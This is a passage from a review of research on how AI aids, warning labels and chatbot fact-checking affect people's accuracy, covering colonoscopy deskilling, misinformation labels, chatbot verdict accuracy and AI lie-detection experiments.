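Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the fall to doctors getting used to AI and becoming less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it, which is a drop in effort rather than a loss of skill.

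In a letter to the same journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment that gives some evidence of how such a habit could form. People's eyes travelled less far across the screen when the AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching the picture. This resembles the lapses of people who relied on automatic monitoring in flight simulators. But the experiment measured eye movements with the AI running, and a doctor could go back to searching properly once it was off.

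In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a kinder interpretation, that doctors reallocate their skills. For example, a doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. That could be a worthwhile trade while the AI is working, but it does little for a patient examined when it's off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

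### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's endoscopy rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, with the two groups matched on patient characteristics. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and excluded colonoscopies by novices.

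The researchers tracked each group's performance over time with a cumulative sum, which is usually a running score that goes up when a doctor finds an adenoma and down when they don't. A steady decline in skill shows up as a bend in the line. Without AI, doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal that published the study, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. It also notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. However, it wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was especially marked among less experienced doctors. All 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

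The study's main advantage over the Polish one is that it covered three years, long enough for a slow loss of skill to appear. But doctors could also improve for other reasons in that time. The better doctors might have improved even faster without AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors in the study found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggested that AI distracts them with trivial growths. The study's researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching had missed. This is plausible, since the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and growths that size are hard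 to overlook, but it would also mean that the matching was imperfect.

### Taking the AI away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. Yuichi Mori, who worked on this trial, also worked on the Polish study.

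The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps while they had it. Afterwards their combined detection rate was higher than at the start, but mostly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, the odds of finding a polyp were practically unchanged, at 1.03 times what they had been before AI. For experienced doctors the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall quite as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but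 includes a fall of about five percentage points.

The experienced doctors are the closest match to the Polish ones, but they are a poor test of dependence because the AI did not improve their results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the system and rarely used it. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they also gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

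The Norwegian trial could also have failed to detect a loss of skill because it did not count polyps under 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any growths they missed were probably mostly small.

Still, both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. A temporary effect would fit a lapse in effort better than a loss of skill. The studies also used different AI systems in different countries, so something other than timing may explain the difference.

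AI may affect trainees differently because they are still building the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better without it than doctors who trained conventionally. But the study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

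### How doctors find out they were wrong

Colonoscopy skills should be easier to keep than fact-checking skills. The doctors in these studies had formal training and had done at least a hundred colonoscopies, and usually thousands. They also get feedback, because a pathologist reports whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, and they can compare that result with what they saw on the screen.

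Pathology reports cover only the growths that doctors remove, not the adenomas they overlook, and a patient with an overlooked adenoma may not develop cancer until years later, if ever. Hospitals partly make up for this missing feedback by comparing doctors' detection rates. Zhou's hospital, for example, reports each doctor's detection rates and withdrawal times, and tries to help those with low detection rates.

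Such figures are too noisy to reveal a decline quickly. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28% of patients could easily find them in only 22% of the next hundred by chance. Doctors may therefore not notice a decline as large as the Polish one until someone pools the results of many colleagues.

The woman with the photograph of the closed bank gets much less feedback. If she wrongly decides that it's fake, she will probably scroll on and never learn that the bank had closed. If she wrongly believes a fake, she may find out, but only if someone publishes a correction and she sees it. Nobody tracks her detection rate, so she can't see it fall. A chatbot could give her the kind of feedback a pathologist gives if she made her own judgment first and then compared it with the chatbot's answer, provided the answer was right. If she asks before forming a view, she has no judgment to compare.

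Feedback may not be enough to prevent a decline, since the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they sent growths to pathology throughout. It is reasonable to infer that feedback helps keep the skill, but none of these studies tested this by varying how much feedback doctors received. In the Japanese study, the weaker doctors worked alongside AI for up to three years without a significant improvement in their unaided detection, which suggests that seeing an aid's answers is not enough to learn from them. According to the editorial on that study, these doctors may also need structured feedback or targeted teaching.

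## Warning labels on news and social media

The AI in the colonoscopy studies marked possible growths and left the diagnosis to doctors and pathologists. A warning label on a social media post is instead a verdict design, meaning a system that tells users whether a claim is true, with or without reasons. Labels are the simplest such design, usually a few words long, and readers see them without asking. In December 2016 Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on stories that fact-checkers had debunked, and researchers have been testing such labels ever since. Human fact-checkers make the judgments behind most labels, but readers are in much the same position as someone with a chatbot's answer, because they have to decide how far to rely on a judgment they didn't make.

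### What labels do to belief in false posts

Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, generally across party lines. Martel and Rand also ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises in *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Participants judged a mix of true and false headlines, and some saw warnings on most of the false ones. Those who saw warnings believed the labelled headlines 27.6% less than those who saw none, and were 24.6% less willing to share them.

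Those percentages are relative to a low starting point, since most people doubt most false headlines anyway. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, give the change in absolute terms. In their experiment, 2,994 Americans rated unlabelled false headlines at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. A "Disputed" tag cut that to 19%, and a "Rated false" tag to 16%. The tags generally worked equally well whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics.

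Labels also work, though less well, on people who distrust fact-checkers. In Martel and Rand's experiments, labels reduced this group's belief in the labelled headlines by 12.9% and their willingness to share them by 16.7%. The researchers suggest that a label may prompt sceptics to look at the headline again and notice what else is wrong with it. If so, labels would give people some practice in judging headlines for themselves. The researchers also suggest that sceptics may trust fact-checkers' competence and object only to their choice of targets, in which case sceptics may simply be accepting the verdict.

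Wrong labels help to distinguish these explanations, because a reader who looks again at a true headline should find less to object to. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, who relied on labels to decide which news to trust even when the labels were mistaken. Skitka's students made the same commission error when they followed a wrong instruction. Horne and Nevo think the error comes from a sensible habit. Most labels people have seen were written by humans and were correct, so people have usually been right to follow them, and they keep doing so where labels are less reliable.

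That habit could become harmful if platforms let AI label posts in bulk and the AI makes more mistakes than human checkers do. Readers may be no warier of AI labels than of others. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared labels attributed to AI, fact-checkers, the platform and other users in an experiment with 2,049 people, and the AI labels were modestly more effective than the rest.

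### When a missing label looks like approval

Fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post, and checking takes time. A leaked Facebook email from 2017 indicated that the company took more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Most false posts therefore have no label when people see them. Readers who are used to labels may assume that a post without one has passed a check.

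Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named this mistake in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) and tested for it in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. Participants who saw no labels gave the false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw labels gave the labeled headlines an average of 0.187 and the unlabeled false headlines 0.229. Both differences were statistically significant but very small.

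The second experiment used a label that was hard to miss, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. In it, 1,568 people who said they would share political content online decided whether to share each of 32 headlines, half of them false. Without labels, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When 12 of the 16 false headlines were stamped, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the four unstamped ones.

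Each label reduced willingness to share a false post by 13.7 percentage points, and each missing label raised it by 6.4 points. If these effects stay the same however many posts have labels, labels would do more harm than good once unlabeled false posts outnumber labeled ones by more than about two to one.

| False posts with a label | Labelled posts shared | Unlabelled false posts shared | Total shared |
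|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 |
| 32 | 5.2 | 24.6 | 29.8 |
| 75 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 21.1 |

With only ten labels, this person shares about four more falsehoods than with no labels. Based on the smaller effects in the first experiment, the break-even point is labeling about a quarter of false posts instead of a third.

It is doubtful, however, that the effects would stay the same. Pennycook and colleagues base their prediction on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If fact-checkers never make mistakes, the formula for an unlabelled post is:

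P(true, given no label) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Here p is the share of all posts that are true, and q is the share that fact-checkers have examined. If half of posts are true and fact-checkers have examined 75% of all posts, a reader should be 80% confident that an unlabeled post is true. If they have examined 5%, she should be 51% confident, barely more than the 50% she would have without labels.

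The researchers had told participants in the second experiment that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, so participants were right to trust them more. Trusting unstamped headlines more would be a mistake on a platform where hardly any headlines are checked.

In this simple model, labels can increase overall belief in falsehoods only if readers overestimate how much has been checked. Suppose 5% of posts are checked. Among readers who know this, average belief in false posts falls slightly, from 50% to 49%, because they stop believing the few that are labelled. Among readers who think 75% are checked, it rises to 76%. Some people do seem to overestimate how much is checked. In the first experiment, 21.5% of participants asked about unlabelled headlines said that fact-checkers had checked and verified them.

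Platforms could remove the ambiguity by labelling true posts as well. Another group in the second experiment saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines, as well as the "FALSE" stamps. They were willing to share only 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, fewer than people who saw no stamps. But their willingness to share unstamped true headlines also fell, from 40.9% to 35.2%, so labelling true posts puts accurate stories that nobody has checked at a disadvantage.

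Evidence for the implied truth effect is weaker in other experiments. Clayton and colleagues tagged four of the six false headlines each participant saw and found no significant rise in belief in the other two. However, their estimate was too imprecise to rule out the effect, and it was close to the estimate from the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. The effect is probably real in some settings, but its size in an ordinary news feed is unknown.

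Readers who take a missing label as approval are making an omission error, like the students who overlooked a problem because their aid had not alerted them to it. They may judge posts worse than they would on a platform without labels, but that doesn't mean they have lost any ability to detect deception. Once they know that a missing label means nothing, they can go back to judging the post itself.

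### Warnings that lower belief in true news

Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Clayton and colleagues gave some participants a general message about misleading articles, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news, before showing them any headlines. The message lowered accuracy ratings by 0.08 points for false headlines and 0.12 points for true ones on a four-point scale. It shifted people's response bias towards "false" without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

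Tags on particular headlines did not lower belief in true headlines. The general message didn't either when people also saw "Rated false" tags, perhaps because the tags focused their suspicion on the tagged headlines.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested longer messages on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. On an imitation Facebook page, each participant in the treatment groups saw two posts containing either fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these messages reduced belief in true claims. In Hong Kong, most of the effects were not statistically significant.

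One version of the fact-checks drew attention to the politician or outlet behind a false claim, and the other to the claim itself. The first significantly lowered belief in true claims in the United States but not in Poland, and the second did so in Poland but not in the United States. These differences look more like noise than evidence that either version is better.

Among Americans, the version about the source reduced accuracy ratings by 0.35 points for false claims and 0.11 for true ones. Discernment improved because ratings of false claims fell by more. But people see far more true claims than false ones. If ten claims in a hundred are false, a reader's ratings would fall by a total of 3.5 points across the false claims and 9.9 across the true ones. The reader could therefore be more discerning but still worse off, unless believing a false claim does much more harm than doubting a true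 one.

When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects on belief, good and bad, had disappeared. This is reassuring about a single exposure, but participants saw only two posts, so the result does not rule out a lasting change in people who see such warnings every day.

### Labels on AI-made content

Platforms have also begun to label posts as AI-generated. These labels describe how the content was made, but many readers treat them as a warning that it may be false.

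Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. Participants saw some in their original wording and others rewritten by ChatGPT. Without labels, they rated the ChatGPT versions as slightly more accurate than the originals. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label reading "False". The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and it also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

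A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested why people rate headlines lower when they are labeled "AI-generated." Some participants were told the label meant that AI had polished a journalist's text or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and the label made no significant difference to their ratings. Others were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and they lowered their ratings about as much as people who got no definition. Most readers therefore seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no journalist was involved.

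Warnings about false news made people noticeably more suspicious of everything else, but Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels had no significant effect on trust in news or on ratings of unlabelled headlines. They also found no implied truth effect from "False" labels, even though every false headline had one and people could safely have believed the rest.

Whether AI made a picture matters more than whether it wrote a headline. If the woman's photograph of a flooded airport is AI-generated, it is no evidence of a flood. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one post each, containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27.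 The AI label had no measurable effect on people's willingness to share the post, while the other two labels reduced it.

In the second experiment, the most effective label, which described the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading, reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. But every image in these experiments was misleading, so the labels may only have made people more doubtful of images in general. The experiments with headlines suggest that general doubt explains at least part of the effect.

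### Before, during or after reading

Most label experiments measure belief within minutes, often with the label still on the screen. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing unaided accuracy. In the study, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. One group saw a "true" or "false" label just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after giving their rating. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

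People who had seen the tags after rating each headline misclassified 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group, and those who had seen the tags alongside the headlines misclassified 8.6% fewer. Tags shown beforehand were of little use. People who had seen them misclassified 6.6% more headlines than the control group in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other.

Tags shown after headlines did better than tags shown alongside them, mainly because of their effect on belief in true headlines. A week later, both groups disbelieved the false headlines to a similar extent, but the group that had seen the tags afterwards was clearly more willing to believe the true ones. This matters for AI checking because Grok judged about half the posts that people asked it to verify to be true.

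Brashier and colleagues attribute the result to feedback. Someone who has just rated a headline has already chosen an answer, which the tag then confirms or corrects. People remember feedback better when it surprises them, for instance when they were confident and wrong, or guessed and were right. If the tag comes first, it brings no such surprise, and the reader may hardly read the headline.

Warnings given in advance worked worst, which also counts against the theory that corrections fail because people refuse to give up beliefs they already hold. If that theory were right, advance warnings should work best, because the reader would never form the false belief. Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the claim and its correction, and that the correction tends to fade.

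This gives some support for judging the bank photograph before asking a chatbot about it. The benefit might be smaller in everyday use, because people who are scrolling often haven't formed a judgment that the tag could correct.

Even the best result in this experiment is evidence of memory rather than skill. Everyone rated the same 36 headlines both times, so participants could improve by remembering which ones had been tagged "false". Testing for transfer, the ability to apply what was learned to claims that were never discussed, would have required new headlines in the second week. The feedback might have taught people something general, such as to be wary of sensational wording, but they would have had to work that out for themselves because a one-word tag gives no reasons.

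On X, users can write short notes explaining why a post is misleading. A note appears under the post if enough other users with differing views rate it helpful. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared these notes with simple flags. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average trust was 0.57 for a flag attributed to the community, 0.59 for one attributed to experts and 0.63 for a note with an explanation. Trust in the notes was 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters.

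A reader could learn a way of checking from a good note. For example, if a note shows that a picture of a flood came from a storm ten years earlier, she might learn to search for older copies of the next picture herself. But her trust in the notes doesn't show that she has learned this, and if she trusts them more, she may have less reason to check anything on her own.

No label study appears to have tested how well people who have long been exposed to labels can judge the truth of new items without them. Many people have had that exposure, since Facebook introduced its first tags a decade ago, but in the experiments it lasts a single session, and the follow-ups by Brashier and by Hoes came only a week later. The implied truth experiments did include headlines that participants had never seen labelled, but these appeared among labelled ones, so participants' ratings reflect what they read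 into a missing label as well as their own ability to judge.

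## Chatbot verdicts on news claims

Unlike a warning label, a chatbot's verdict goes to someone who asked for it, usually with reasons. It is often the only verdict that person will get. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the posts people asked Grok about had no user-written note on X, not even a draft that other users had yet to approve. When a note did appear, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, while Grok typically replied in 59 seconds.

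### An early ChatGPT as fact-checker

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested what people do with chatbot verdicts on news claims. They used ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023, so their results are outdated as a measure of the technology, but the experiment is still the most detailed of its kind.

The researchers took 40 real headlines about American politics, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. They asked ChatGPT whether each claim was likely to be true. Then they showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and some could click to see it. A fourth group saw fact-checks written by a person.

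| ChatGPT's answer | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines, but it labeled only three of the true ones as true and four as false. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw all of ChatGPT's answers than among people who saw none, with a confidence interval from 10 points lower to 1 point higher. Among people who could choose whether to see them, it was almost the same as among people who saw none.

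ChatGPT's verdicts made people's judgments worse on some headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it gave an unsure verdict on rose by 9.1. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT labeled correctly. People therefore seem to have been swayed more by its wrong or unsure verdicts than by its correct ones, though the harmful effects come from only six headlines and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

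In this experiment, ChatGPT answered "unsure" for 13 true headlines and two false ones, so 87% of the headlines it was unsure about were true. Participants had no way of knowing this. If they had known and believed every such headline, they would have gained far more accuracy on the true ones than they lost on the false ones.

When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. Participants who opened an answer were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline than those who left it closed, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headline false. This difference doesn't show that the answers made people more gullible, because participants chose whether to open them. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation, or wanted to see whether the AI was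 wrong.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, far more than ChatGPT's did, but the comparison cannot show that people respond better to humans than to AI. Every human fact-check was correct and began by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, while ChatGPT gave a correct, definite answer for only 21 of the 40 headlines. The researchers also added the human condition a year later, at the request of reviewers, with new participants and headlines that were by then a year older. The result does show that a good fact-checker helps mainly by leading people to believe more true headlines. This accounted for nearly all of the 18 points, and ChatGPT's answers were least useful on those headlines.

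### How accurate chatbots are in 2026

Chatbots can now search the web, so they can confirm a true story published that morning, which ChatGPT could not do in 2023. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which appears to report the audit that Stanford HAI described, found that commercial chatbots answered 88% of questions about fresh news correctly on average, and that the best reached about 95%. The questions did not ask the chatbots to check rumours.

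Chatbots can also retrieve the right evidence in a search and still fail to use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) showed this by testing models on 225 facts that had changed after the models finished training. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered only 23% of a set of open questions about such facts, so it needed the search results to answer most of them.

Even a model given the right document can make errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models add claims the document does not support. This hallucination rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest releases from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google. An unsupported detail does not necessarily make the verdict wrong, but a user who repeats it may be repeating something false.

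Political claims are harder to fact-check than claims about most other subjects. DeVerna's group returned to them in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) and found that models with web search and step-by-step reasoning still performed poorly unless someone gave them selected evidence.

According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rating company NewsGuard found false information in 35% of chatbots' responses to its prompts on news topics in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, but by 2025 the chatbots answered every prompt. In an audit described in HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), experts rated 49.6% of chatbots' answers to health questions problematic, though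 the researchers had picked subjects prone to misinformation and tested the chatbots in February 2025.

These tests measure different things and some are already old, so their results can't be combined into one accuracy figure. A good chatbot now answers a plain question about a well-reported event correctly at least about nine times in ten. It is less reliable on a rumour that starts from a false assumption, and it no longer answers "unsure", as ChatGPT did more than a third of the time in 2023.

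### Accepting right answers and catching wrong ones

Someone using a chatbot can go wrong by rejecting a correct verdict or by accepting an incorrect one. How much each mistake matters depends on how often the chatbot is right. On true-or-false questions:

accuracy with the chatbot = a × F + (1 − a) × C

Here a is the share of the chatbot's verdicts that are right, F is the share of right verdicts the user follows, and C is the share of wrong verdicts the user catches.

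Suppose the woman with the airport photograph judges 70% of pictures correctly on her own. She then uses a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, following 97% of its right verdicts and catching only 10% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy would rise to 88%, even though she rarely catches the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot were right only 60% of the time and she used it in the same way, her accuracy would be 62%, lower than when she judges alone. She would break even with a chatbot that is right about 69% of the time.

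Whether relying on a chatbot appears to help or hurt people's judgement can depend on how accurate researchers choose to make it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more answered more questions correctly when it was right and fewer when it was wrong. People who knew more about how chatbots work did better on the questions where the chatbot was wrong.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used advice that was almost always wrong. Its 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the web rarely mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make them up. The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash to supply the advice. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the hardest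 question but were often right on the others.

Participants could always decline to answer. In the second of the five experiments, 44% of responses from people without AI were some form of "I don't know", compared with 3% from people who could ask the AI. In later experiments, participants who earned nothing extra for being right answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

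The shift in answers is clearest in the fourth experiment, in which some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for "I don't know".

| | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
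| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under this payment rule, people without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions and people with AI about 36 cents. Paying people made them more careful. They asked the AI 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity for it. The improvement supports this conclusion, but at ten cents a question, most of the gap between people with and without AI remained.

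They also argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. This is less convincing, because whether it is sensible to trust an adviser depends on what you can know at the time, and nobody told the participants that the AI was wrong. Someone who has used chatbots for a year and found them mostly right has a decent reason to expect the next answer to be right too. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. If people had used the AI only when they didn't know the answer, they would have got as many right as the group without it. Instead they gave up correct answers for incorrect ones and felt more confident as a result.

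AI advice can affect people who didn't ask for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do above search results. With no money at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. This matters for news because "I don't know" is often the right response to a photograph of a closed bank in the first hour after it appears, and a reader who waits can't be fooled in the meantime. We don't know how much of this caution people would lose with an AI that was usually right, though its advice would then do much less damage.

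### Conversation, confidence and checking

A chatbot's conversational style can also affect how credible people find its claims. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave everyone incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who used a more conversational version found the information more credible.

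Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it before going on, and some could choose whether to click. The icon did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked became more sceptical, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked. People who choose to click are probably more suspicious to begin with, so the optional button's effect may be smaller than it appears. Since every answer was wrong, more suspicion was always an improvement, and the experiment couldn't test whether the buttons would also make people doubt correct answers, as general warnings about false news do.

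Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025), in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, studied people who used a chatbot to learn about politics rather than to check a claim. They gave 895 people in the United States and India articles about political parties, selected either by a ChatGPT-based search or by Google News. Some people read the articles as a list, and others discussed them with a chatbot. The table compares each group with the one it omits, apparently the people who read a list from Google News. Differences are in units of roughly one standard deviation.

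| | Knowledge people felt they had gained | Confidence | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's selection, as a list | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| ChatGPT's selection, with a chatbot | +0.41 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| Google News selection, with a chatbot | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.06 |

People who used either chatbot felt better informed and more confident, both by statistically significant margins. Among the differences in discernment, only the −0.19 was statistically significant. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) labels the discernment column in its table "susceptibility", which would reverse its meaning, but describes the result as lower discernment.

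The results give little support to the researchers' claim that the chatbot caused the drop in scores, which they base on comparing its users with people who received the same content as a list. People who read ChatGPT's selection as a list also scored 0.15 lower, so conversation accounts for a further drop of only about 0.05, well within the margin of error. With Google News articles the drop was 0.06, so the choice of articles may have mattered more than the chatbot. Conversation clearly made people feel they knew more, but there was no sign that they could tell true from false any better.

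The evidence on who was affected is contradictory. *The News with ChatGPT*, which seems to be an earlier version of the same work, reports larger declines in discernment among participants who were not men, but the later tables show the decline among men.

### When the verdict is an accusation

People may also ask an AI whether a particular person is lying, rather than whether a news claim is true. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart. They then asked 2,040 other people to judge one statement each, with a 50 pence bonus for a correct answer. Everyone knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money.

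One group had no help, another always saw the algorithm's verdict, and a third could buy the verdict for 5 pence. If half of the statements each group judged were lies, the groups' accuracy figures imply the following rates.

| | Lies called lies | True statements called lies | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 16% | 23% | 46% | −0.26 |
| Verdict always shown | 37% | 24% | 56% | 0.37 |
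| Verdict for sale | 33% | 31% | 51% | 0.04 |
| Algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 67% | 0.94 |

People without the algorithm accused only 19% of writers, and their accuracy was no better than guessing. People who always saw its verdict caught more than twice as many lies, with almost no increase in false accusations. They were still less accurate than the algorithm, because they accepted only 40% of its "lie" verdicts but 87% of its "truth" verdicts. Rejecting so many "lie" verdicts also protected honest writers, since the algorithm on its own would have accused nearly half of them.

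Only 31% of the third group bought the verdict, but they followed it much more often. When the algorithm labeled a statement a lie, 85% of them accused the writer. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the algorithm lets people shift responsibility for an accusation away from themselves. That could make an inaccurate algorithm dangerous when the people most eager to use it rely on its verdicts. In this study, 37% of the statements it labeled as lies were true.

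Buyers were not simply more suspicious people. In a fourth group, the researchers let people ask for the verdict and then withheld it. Those who asked accused 28% of writers and those who didn't ask accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

As with lie detection in general, people have little skill here to lose. But their readiness to accuse others could change, and that change might carry over to judgments they make without the algorithm. The experiment involved only one statement per person, which is too few to form a habit. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people also sometimes dismiss an AI's accusation when they should have believed it.

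### Correcting a belief for good

The most encouraging evidence about AI and false beliefs comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a later and stronger model than the one DeVerna tested, then replied to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one true.

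Few one-off attempts to correct false beliefs have worked this well, especially with people who have defended a theory for years. The warnings and fact-checks that Hoes and colleagues tested lost their effect within a week.

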